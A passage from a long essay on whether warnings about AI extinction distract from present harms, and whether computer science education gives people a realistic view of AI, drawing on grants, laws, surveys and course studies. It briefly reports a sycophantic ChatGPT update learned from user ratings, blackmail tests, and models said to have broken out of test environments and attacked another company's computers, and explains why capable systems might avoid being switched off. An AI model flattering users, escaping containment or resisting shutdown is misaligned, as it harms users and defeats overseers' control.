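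All these counts predate September 2026, when warnings from AI company employees made headlines for weeks. Mollick was talking about that autumn, and he could be right about it even if Nature was wrong about 2023.

### Research money

Grant records from 2023 show no sign that the alarm of that spring took money from organisations working on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, Ford gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public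 interest.

Funding has grown since then. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that covers work, education, democracy and the arts. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of research on losing control of AI, had announced a $40 million call for technical safety research in February 2025. These are different kinds of commitment, and the totals don't include government and company spending. Still, people who want to study AI's effects on workers or artists still seem to have funders.

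One reason may be that the money comes from different people, as Musk's did in 2015. One grant can displace another only if the same funder might have made either. That is more often true of governments, which have one science budget, but nobody seems to have counted their grants in a way that would show whether displacement happens.

We also can't tell from the grants what would have happened without the alarm. Ford might have given even more. But if the effect were as strong as some critics suggested in 2023, at least some of these organisations would probably have lost funding.

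### Laws and lawsuits

Distraction would matter most in lawmaking, because legislators' time is scarce. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears about human existence were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee didn't rule out catastrophe, however.

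Since then, several governments have acted on both kinds of danger, often within months of each other:

| | Present harms | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ban on AI "nudification" apps, from December 2026 | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, from August 2025 |
| California | Chatbot rules for suicidal users and minors, signed October 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports, signed September 2025 |
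| New York | Rules for companion chatbots, from November 2025 | Safety rules for frontier developers, signed December 2025 |
| United States (federal) | Take It Down Act against intimate deepfakes, signed May 2025 | Voluntary commitments in the White House accord, September 2026 |

California is the clearest case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on the most capable models on 29 September 2025 and the chatbot law two weeks later. The chatbot law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risks and signed a series of bills on deepfakes and other uses of generative AI. If either subject was displacing the other in Sacramento, present harms were displacing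 catastrophic risks.

At the US federal level, too, the binding law addresses present harms. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The European Union has acted on some present harms but delayed protection from others. Its ban on nudification apps, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so people who face discrimination by software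 will wait longer for protection.

Alarm about extinction is an unlikely cause of this apparent displacement. The European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and companies complained about the burden. Similarly, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in October 2025, objecting that it might in effect ban minors from using the products. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill. Opponents of these rules would have had commercial reasons to oppose them even without alarm about superintelligence.

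State prosecutors have also kept working on present harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), and Florida had sued in June. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The October suits came five weeks after Coxon's warning, during the loudest alarm so far, but cases like these take months to prepare. The laws of 2025 are better evidence that alarm need not displace work on present harms, since legislators wrote them after two years of public warnings about extinction.

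Even so, a list of laws can show only that alarm hasn't stopped legislators from dealing with present harms, not whether they would have done more without it. California might have passed three laws on chatbots if it hadn't been busy with frontier models. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff time and failed bills between legislatures that heard more about extinction and those that heard less.

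### When the two causes helped each other and when they competed

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is an early example of progress on both advanced AI risks and present harms. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the displacement of workers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of existential harm could draw money and legislators' attention away from present harms, called the order "quite comprehensive".

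In the summer of 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Child-safety campaigners, musicians and groups worried about catastrophe all opposed the plan because it threatened state laws that each of them supported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who compares AI to electricity, once thought the alarm was a distraction. In 2025 he publicly admitted that he had been wrong about both individual opinions and policy. He thought the two coalitions had benefited from each other in policy since the 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view deserves some weight because he remains sceptical of the predictions of doom and had no reason to defend them.

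But alarm about advanced AI has sometimes competed with attention to present harms. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about potentially catastrophic dangers, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers answered that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on graver dangers. However, the government also set up a team on criminal misuse, which covers present harms such as fraud and child abuse images.

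Some of the people most afraid of extinction have the opposite complaint, that smaller issues have derailed the discussion of whether AI will kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi didn't report testing this. Even if warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about bias, campaigns about bias might make "AI safety" sound like a partisan cause and so reduce conservatives' support for it.

The conflict is sharpest over remedies. If a government allowed only licensed companies to train the most capable models, inspectors could watch them all. That might reduce the chance of losing control, but it would also protect the largest companies from competition, which would worsen the concentration of power that Gebru and colleagues complained about. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.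 Giving both causes more attention wouldn't resolve these disagreements.

### Whether the line between present and future harm holds

The distraction hypothesis depends on present harms and existential risk being separate subjects, and most people seem to see them that way. In Hoes and Gilardi's analysis, participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, so someone worried about one kind wasn't necessarily worried about the other.

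Present harms and the risks of advanced AI can share a technical cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they told it. The company traced the problem partly to new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like agreement, so training on their ratings taught the model to agree. This is a present harm for someone with delusions, and the state attorneys general now allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions. It is also a small example of the gaming of human feedback that Paul Christiano warns about. A reliable way to prevent it would address both problems.

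*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods make people distrust health authorities, a future pandemic could kill many more of them, even if AI never escapes human control. On this view, some work on misinformation is also work on existential risk, so moving funding from misinformation to superintelligence might mean moving it from one existential risk to another.

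In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. This is true of some remedies. Independent tests before release, liability for damage and a duty to report serious incidents would all be useful against both a chatbot that harms teenagers and a model that breaks out of its test environment.

Other remedies address either present harms or the risks of advanced AI, but not both. A ban on nudification apps protects women and children from a cruel form of abuse, but it won't stop a very capable model from deceiving its operators. A limit on training runs might delay such a model, but it wouldn't stop software from rejecting qualified applicants for the wrong reasons, since that software may be ten years old and run on an ordinary office computer.

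## Whether computer science education gives a realistic picture

Almost everybody in the dispute about AI is in favour of education. Critics of the alarm often make a stronger claim, that teaching people some computer science would cure much of their fear. That claim has three premises:

1. People fear AI largely because they don't know how it works.
2. Learning some computer science teaches them how it works.
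3. Once they know how it works, their unfounded fear goes away.

The third premise can be true even if education doesn't make people calmer overall. Learning that a lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps will probably make someone feel better about lifts, but learning what asbestos fibres do to the lungs won't make them feel better about asbestos. Education should make people less afraid of AI only if AI is safer than they think, which is what the two sides disagree about.

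Tess Posner, who ran AI4ALL, an American non-profit that introduces school students to AI, made an early version of the argument in *Preventing an Artificial-Intelligence Fueled Dystopia, One Student at a Time* (Posner, 2017). Posner blamed "fear and confusion" on the obscurity of how AI works and where companies use it. But Posner also warned about racially biased software in prisons, and wanted a wider range of students to learn AI so that they could build something better.

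### Littman's case for programming

Michael Littman, who called an AI takeover science fiction in 2015, has since written *Code to Joy* (2023) to teach some programming to people who are not computer scientists. In an AIhub interview, also titled *Code to Joy* (2023), Littman explains that each chapter covers one building block of programs, such as loops, variables or conditionals, and shows that readers already use it in ordinary life. A conditional is an instruction that applies only if something is true. Littman finds conditionals in weddings and in a Jewish prayer book, where one passage has 14 conditions to check before reading it. Each chapter also introduces an idea from machine learning, so the book covers more than rules that people write by hand.

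The book's case for programming is mainly about power. Brown CS's *Michael Littman's New Book Recommends That We "Code To Joy"* quotes Littman as saying that learning to code is fundamentally "about empowerment", whether people are excited about AI, concerned about it, or both. Littman told AIhub that if people don't learn to tell machines what they want, companies will do it for them, and the machines will serve somebody else's interests. He wanted to fix this "before we lose any more of our autonomy." His warning is about companies, not superintelligence, so a reader could accept it without becoming more or less afraid of advanced AI.

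Littman was more reassuring on a podcast in September 2025. According to Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he thinks humour is a good way to counter unfounded fears, and he once helped turn Michael Jackson's *Thriller* into an a cappella song about overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. He said AI is "not magic" and "not an evil spirit", and added, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs".

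The first two remarks are true, and some people need to hear them. But the serious worry about advanced AI never involved spirits, and a very capable machine with a badly specified goal would also be a program. The third remark is true today in the sense that people own the computers and can unplug them. That doesn't settle whether people will still control much more capable programs, and neither does the fact that they are programs. A computer virus is also just a program, and its author often can't stop it once it has spread.

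### The 2021 panel

Littman also chaired the 17-member panel, which included Toby Walsh, that wrote the second report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100) in 2021. The panel wrote in *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved* that public understanding was starting to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears" towards discrimination, inequality and lost jobs. It thought the media exaggerated AI's potential for both good and harm. It also thought people knew too little about the AI they already used, such as spam filters and satellite navigation, and sometimes blamed AI for harms that come from technology companies' business models.

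The panel called for researchers to educate the public, with two qualifications. First, teachers should give accurate and balanced information without pretending that there is a "single objective, disinterested, and neutral view" of AI. Different groups face different risks, so a lorry driver and a software investor may know the same facts about self-driving lorries and reasonably feel differently about them. Second, the panel thought it most important to move beyond educating the public to having a conversation with people in which they help decide what happens with AI.

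AI100 held up climate scientists as a model because they got much better at talking to the public after being reluctant at first. They are an awkward example for anyone who hopes education will calm people down, since they went to the public largely because they thought people weren't worried enough.

### The deficit model

The panel's preference for conversation reflects decades of research on how the public thinks about science. In 1985 Britain's Royal Society published a report urging scientists to improve public understanding of their work. Many such campaigns were based on the assumption that people distrust science because they lack knowledge, and that experts can fix this by supplying the facts. Social scientists later called this assumption the "deficit model". The argument about fear of AI fits the model if its premise is that ignorance is the main cause of the fear.

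Researchers have found that knowledge matters less than the model predicts. In a 2008 paper, Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who know more science have slightly more favourable attitudes to it. The link also depends on the subject. In a British study from 1995, Geoffrey Evans and John Durant found that people who knew more science were keener on science in general but less keen on morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that, among 1,540 Americans, those with the best scientific knowledge and numeracy were more divided about climate change along the lines of their cultural values than the rest, but no more worried about it. People seem to use what they know partly to defend what they already think.

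Sometimes the public also has good reasons for distrust. In 1986 rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, and the government told sheep farmers that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. The scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. But the grass on the peaty hills kept absorbing it, and the last restrictions ended in 2012. Teaching the farmers about radioactivity wouldn't have done much to restore their trust. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed them, found that they had come to distrust the scientists because of how the scientists had behaved, including ignoring what the farmers knew about their own land.

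Distrust of AI companies may be similar. Someone who is afraid because the heads of AI companies signed a statement about extinction has not misunderstood how a neural network works. To change that person's mind, a teacher would have to explain why those executives were wrong, which takes more than an introductory programming lesson.

Teaching may still help. The research is mostly about attitudes to science as a whole, and a specific false belief, such as that a chatbot hates its user, may be much easier to correct.

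### What people who know more about AI think

Surveys can show whether people who know more about AI fear it less, but not whether their knowledge is the reason. The most careful work is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, by the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025). Receptivity means willingness to use AI. In most of their seven studies, they tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions, whereas earlier researchers had often asked people to rate their own knowledge. They also asked four groups to guess the result, and most people in each predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. So did all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company.

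Instead, in a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the American population, those who scored lower on the test were more willing to let AI do jobs such as inventing a recipe or telling a funny story. The correlation was about −0.32, fairly strong for this kind of study. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. In another study, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

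One of the studies, by Tully and colleagues, also asked 1,000 people how much they feared, among other things, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who knew less about AI were more afraid. Each extra correct answer out of 17 went with a drop of 0.09 points on a seven-point fear scale, so someone with 15 right would on average be about half a point less afraid than someone with 10 right. This supports the education argument only weakly, because the correlation is about −0.11, which means that knowledge of AI accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in fear between people.

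The people who knew least about AI were more afraid of it, thought it less capable, and wanted to use it more. Education could therefore reduce both fear and enthusiasm. In a summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), Tully and colleagues worry that education will reduce the awe that gets people to try AI, and suggest that courses should protect the excitement. A teacher who wants students to have a realistic picture of AI has no reason to protect that excitement. They also acknowledge that people who find AI magical may overestimate what it can do.

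Experts are a more extreme case of people who know a lot about AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* gives more detail.

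| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

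Experts are much less worried than the public about jobs but just as worried about bias and false information, which suggests that knowledge doesn't simply make people calmer. Experts aren't always more optimistic about jobs, either, since 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

Experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to knowledge. They chose to work on AI, they earn their living from it, and 76% of them expected it to benefit them personally. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Of those at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. These experts all know a great deal about AI, so something else must explain much of their disagreement. The comparison doesn't cover human extinction, so it can't show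 whether experts fear that less than the public does.

Several small studies of students have looked at "AI anxiety", which usually combines worries about losing jobs, having to learn AI and AI going wrong. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* (Satmaz and Adıyaman, 2026) found that among 335 trainee teachers in Türkiye, those with higher AI literacy were less anxious. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports the same pattern, but warns that this doesn't show teaching would reduce anxiety. In *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students*, students who had taken AI courses were less likely to be highly anxious, but not significantly less likely to be moderately anxious. *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, also about nursing students, found no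 significant link between AI education and anxiety after accounting for other factors. Even a consistent link might only mean that anxious students avoid AI courses.

### Fear before and after a course

To find out whether teaching reduces fear, researchers have to measure people's fear before and after a course. Ideally they would also measure a similar group that took no course, since a frightening news story during the term could affect both groups.

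Courses seem to teach people something, so the second premise has some support. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a public course on responsible AI whose students rated their own understanding out of 10. In the summer of 2023 the average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 among the 12 who completed both surveys, and that autumn it rose from 4.19 to 5.89 among 18. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), about a course at the University of Texas, reports that ratings rose on all ten questions about AI literacy. But the students gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end, and people who have just finished a course may be inclined to underrate what they knew before it.

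The largest of the recent studies that measured feelings about AI is from Cyprus. In *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues describe a free online course they taught to the general public from April to June 2025. Its eight units covered subjects such as machine learning, language technology and trustworthy AI, and 169 of the 343 people who registered completed it. Their AI literacy rose. Their positive attitudes rose very slightly, from 3.79 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant. Their negative attitudes went from 2.73 to 2.76, a change well within chance. The negative scale is a reasonable if rough measure of fear, because it includes statements that AI is dangerous and might take control of people.

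A smaller study had the same result. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* followed 34 trainee teachers whose course included AI. Their average anxiety went from 3.69 to 3.74. With so few people, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.4, so the study might have missed a modest effect. The "sociotechnical blindness" part of the scale, which covers fears that AI will be misused or get out of control, went from 3.87 to 3.97, also well within chance.

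In *AI Literacy in a Basic Communication Course*, Petricini and Cruz added weekly AI exercises to an online public speaking course at Penn State. Students chatted with Microsoft's Copilot, watched a video about AI's risks, and used the software to help with speeches and CVs. Among 133 students, tension about using AI tools went down and enjoyment went up, while confidence in their own ability fell at first. Petricini and Cruz couldn't match each student's answers before and after, and had no comparison group. More importantly, they measured how nervous students were about using the tools, and a student could stop being nervous about Copilot but still think that superintelligence might kill everyone.

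A course would presumably have to discuss catastrophe to reduce fear of it, and the result then depends on who teaches it. At a Harvard event on extinction risk in March 2026, for example, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a Harvard physicist's objections for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%, among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

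Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. But the study does show that an hour of teaching can make newcomers more afraid. Their confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which seems like a lot after one event. An hour with Littman might well have made them less afraid. At most, this evidence supports the third premise by showing that general courses on AI leave fear of it roughly unchanged, while a persuasive speaker can shift it.

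### What AI experts know about the risk

People who warn about advanced AI have their own version of the deficit model, in which scepticism comes from ignorance. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics and about a tenth worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

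Two of the safety ideas matter most here. "Instrumental convergence" is the prediction that machines with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make coffee and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both have a reason to avoid being switched off. "Scalable oversight" means ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

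Among the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same about scalable oversight. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, a figure that Field's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. Those who knew the ideas were more worried. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

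Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. Safety researchers are probably a good part of the 25, and they learned these terms because they were worried enough to make a career of it. Teaching the same terms to sceptics probably won't make them worried.

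Field also tried teaching participants by giving each of them a short passage to read, chosen at random from four. One was by Stuart Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and one was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of education, but if lack of information were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by a leading expert should have made a noticeable difference.

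The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so each side can be partly right in calling the other ignorant. An engineer may know exactly how to train a network but never have thought about what happens when it is more capable than its supervisors, while a safety researcher who has thought about little else may have only a vague grasp of the engineering. Seventy-seven percent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the engineers weren't dismissing the subject.

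Technical students may also need help noticing what could go wrong with the systems they learn to build. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students, many of them in computing, and found that they were much more concerned about risks the researchers named than about risks they had to spot themselves in a described situation.

### Less fear or more accurate fear

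Most of these studies treat a fall in anxiety as a success. That makes sense for a nurse who is too nervous to use a hospital's new software, but much less for fear of advanced AI, which could be too low as well as too high. Courses should aim for fear that fits the evidence, so a good course would frighten some of its students.

Suppose a class has 20 students. Ten think chatbots secretly hate people, and rate their fear of AI at 8 out of 10. The other ten think a computer can only do what a programmer wrote, so nothing can go badly wrong, and rate their fear at 2. A good course corrects both mistakes, and everybody ends up at 5. The average is 5 both before and after the course, so a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that the course did nothing, although every student changed their mind.

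The flat results from Cyprus and from the trainee teachers could therefore hide a useful shift towards the middle. Such a shift would make students' answers less spread out. Among the trainee teachers, however, the standard deviation of anxiety was 1.27 before the course and 1.24 after it, so the frightened and the unworried don't seem to have moved closer together.

A course at Yale came closer to measuring accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Future Presidents*, by Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, describes the spring 2024 course, which taught AI to students who mostly studied other subjects and promised "no math, no programming". In the first assignment, students predicted when AI would reach certain milestones, such as writing a top-ten pop song. In the last, they could revise their predictions, citing whatever had changed their minds. Most students became more optimistic about some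 things and more pessimistic about others. One wrote that the most important lesson was not to overestimate AI in the short run or underestimate it in the long run.

A revised prediction may still be wrong. But because predictions with dates can eventually be checked, a teacher could go back in five years and see whether the course had improved them, which isn't possible with ratings of anxiety.

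The Yale course also shows why the 2021 panel warned against claiming a neutral view. Candon and colleagues tried hard to be balanced and discussed even the most alarmist opinions. Yet their opening lectures, "10 Things about AI", included the statements that "it is easy to over-estimate AI's capabilities" and that "winter will come", meaning that funding and interest would collapse as they had in earlier decades. Both views were reasonable in 2024. But the second is a forecast that hasn't come true so far, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI. A student who took the two statements as facts would have left with a less realistic picture.

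### What a beginner's program leaves out

Whether computer science gives a realistic picture of AI also depends on which computer science people learn. Suppose a beginner writes a spam filter with one rule, which moves any message containing the word "free" to the spam folder. The next day a friend writes, "Are you free for a meeting?", and the message goes to spam. The beginner reads the program, finds the line responsible, and changes it.

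This correctly teaches the beginner that the computer ran the line exactly as written, even though the result wasn't what the beginner wanted, and that it didn't dislike the friend. It also shows that the mistake was in one place, where the person who wrote the program could find and fix it. Someone who had thought of computers as mysterious would come away with a better, and probably calmer, idea of them.

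Now suppose the filter has to learn. It gives each word a number, called a weight, which starts at zero. To judge a message it adds up the weights of the words in it, and if the total is above zero it calls the message spam. Whenever it gets a genuine message wrong, it subtracts 1 from the weight of each word in the message. Whenever it misses spam, it adds 1 to each. To keep the sums short, it looks only at the words "free" and "meeting", and it has two messages to learn from:

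- The first is spam and contains "free". The total is 0, so the filter misses it, and the weight of "free" goes up to 1.
- The second is the friend's, with both words. The total is 1, so the filter wrongly calls it spam. The weight of "free" goes back to 0 and that of "meeting" drops to −1.
- The first comes round again. The total is 0, so the filter misses it again, and "free" goes back up to 1.

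From then on it gets both right, since the spam scores 1 and the friend's message scores 1 − 1 = 0. But the filter has learned from just two examples that the word "meeting" makes a message trustworthy, a rule nobody wrote. It's a bad rule, because a spammer who writes "Free money, no meeting needed" will get through.

Anyone can see why a spam filter with two weights made a mistake, but OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Both use ordinary arithmetic, and the computer follows its instructions exactly. Those instructions are to multiply and add, and none of them is about lying, flattery or anything else people care about. Researchers can work out what some parts of such a network do, but nobody can read through it and find the line responsible for a particular answer.

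A trained network can have behaviours that no programmer put there and that programmers can't always remove. Beginners who have only written programs by hand may assume otherwise. Littman told AIhub that ordinary programming is "all rules, no examples" while machine learning is "all examples, no rules". He would like researchers to combine the two, as people do when they explain things to one another.

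The Yale course had a good way to teach the problem without programming. Students used a simulator to wire up a simple vehicle with two wheels and two sensors, and saw that small changes to the wiring produced complicated behaviour. They then had to work out the wiring of a mystery vehicle by watching it move, which Candon and colleagues report could be extremely challenging. In a later assignment, students could change a real neural network of about a dozen artificial neurons and see how easily it learned something different. After that, they could appreciate why it is hard to know what happens inside a network billions of times as large.

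In a realistic lesson in 2026, a teacher would keep Littman's point that AI isn't magic and add that nobody writes most of its rules. The teacher would explain that training strengthens whatever scores well, which may not be what people wanted, as with the boat-racing program. The lesson would also have to cover what AI systems can now do besides talk. A beginner can stop a runaway program by closing the window, but an agent that can send email and run software may have done something irreversible before anyone stops it. Students should hear about the blackmail tests, and also that the testers made up the situations. They should also learn that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is and that experts disagree widely about it.

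This lesson would reassure some students, particularly those who had pictured the menacing robots in films. Others would find it more frightening than the films, where somebody usually understands the machine, because they would learn that nobody fully understands how advanced AI works.

### Whether alarm takes anything away from education

In one version of the distraction hypothesis, fear of superintelligence uses up attention that should go to teaching. If so, computer science education should have grown more slowly, or shrunk, as the warnings got louder.

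The share of American schools that teach computer science has grown. Posner wrote in 2017 that only about 40% of schools reported offering it. Code.org, a non-profit that campaigns for the subject, uses a stricter definition and counts only public high schools. By its figures, 35% offered a basic course in 2018, 53% in 2022, 57.5% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The pause letter and the statement on extinction both came out in 2023, and the share kept rising. Only about 6% of high school students were taking such a course in a given year, so much remains to be done, but that was true long before the warnings.

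The number of bachelor's degrees American universities awarded in computer and information sciences rose from about 60,000 in 2014–15 to about 108,000 in 2021–22. In autumn 2025, however, 62% of the computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey said their undergraduate enrolment had fallen. New graduates were struggling to find programming jobs, and students could see that AI was writing more and more code. These are reasons to avoid a programming degree whether a student thinks AI will be wonderful or disastrous, so fear of extinction is an unlikely cause of the declines.

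Universities have been adding AI courses for people outside computer science. The University of Pittsburgh's *AI Literacy Happens At SCI* (2025) announced one for spring 2026, partly because people often assume that AI means only tools like ChatGPT. Publicity about AI, including the frightening kind, may help fill such courses, though nobody seems to have tested this. These courses seem to spend little time on advanced AI. Of the 24 lectures in the Yale course, one was on artificial general intelligence and one on the future of AI, while others covered bias, job loss, deepfakes and medicine.

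Some of the people who warn about advanced AI also pay for education about it. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the statement on extinction. Their companies sell chatbots to schools, so they also have a commercial motive and may prefer lessons in using their products.

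Courses that teach only how to use AI tools are a more plausible threat to computer science than alarm about AI is. In August 2026 the Computing Research Association published a set of definitions for education officials who have to decide what counts as teaching computer science or AI. The association insists that AI literacy needs a foundation in computer science. It mainly objects to tool-only courses, which leave students "able to operate AI, but not able to build or evaluate it." It also lists eight common misconceptions, such as that computer science is only coding or that AI is replacing it, and none of them is about superintelligence or catastrophe.

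The association has an interest here, since its members teach computer science and many are losing students. But it is right that using a chatbot teaches very little about how chatbots work. A school could give every pupil an hour a week with one and report high participation in AI education, while the pupils still didn't know whether anyone wrote the chatbot's rules.

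## How public fear affects what scientists, companies and governments say

Arguments about advanced AI are partly about how other people will react. A scientist who thinks the danger is small may avoid saying so on television for fear of sounding careless, and one who thinks it is large may keep quiet to avoid starting a panic. Their public statements therefore aren't always a good guide to what they think.

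### Scientists' worries about the public's reaction

Some computer scientists worry that frightened people will turn against their whole field. The AI100 panel of 2016 warned that misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition to technology that would benefit everyone, and that badly informed regulation could stifle research or drive it abroad. Something similar happened with genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004, largely because of public opposition, though there was little evidence that eating the existing ones harmed anyone.

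AI research is especially exposed to public fear because people use one name for very different things. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, points out that the systems that drive cars and study proteins have very little to do with large language models. He concludes that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stall AI in general. That is true if a rule applies only to those two companies, but voters who are afraid of "AI" may not make the distinction. A biologist who uses AI to study proteins could then lose a grant because of something a chatbot did.

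Other scientists have the opposite worry, that reassurance will look like negligence. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell mocked AI researchers who reassure the public by predicting that their field will fail. He compared them to a bus driver heading for a cliff who tells the passengers not to worry, because the bus will run out of petrol first.

A scientist who fears giving false reassurance will tend to sound more worried than the evidence justifies, while one who fears raising a false alarm will tend to sound calmer. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian town of L'Aquila, an official told residents that scientists saw no danger, and agreed that they should relax with a glass of wine. A week later an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, though an appeal court later cleared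 the scientists. An example of false alarm came in 1976, when American officials expected a deadly flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and a few hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

Giving the odds helps, but the audience may not understand them as the speaker meant them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, passengers would not take it as shorthand. They would have a point, because a 10% chance is very high even if the speaker isn't sure of the figure.

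### The warnings of September 2026

The best-known warning so far followed a summer of bad news. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real systems. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools to deliberately pace AI development. The letter had about 1,337 signatures, according to Clark.

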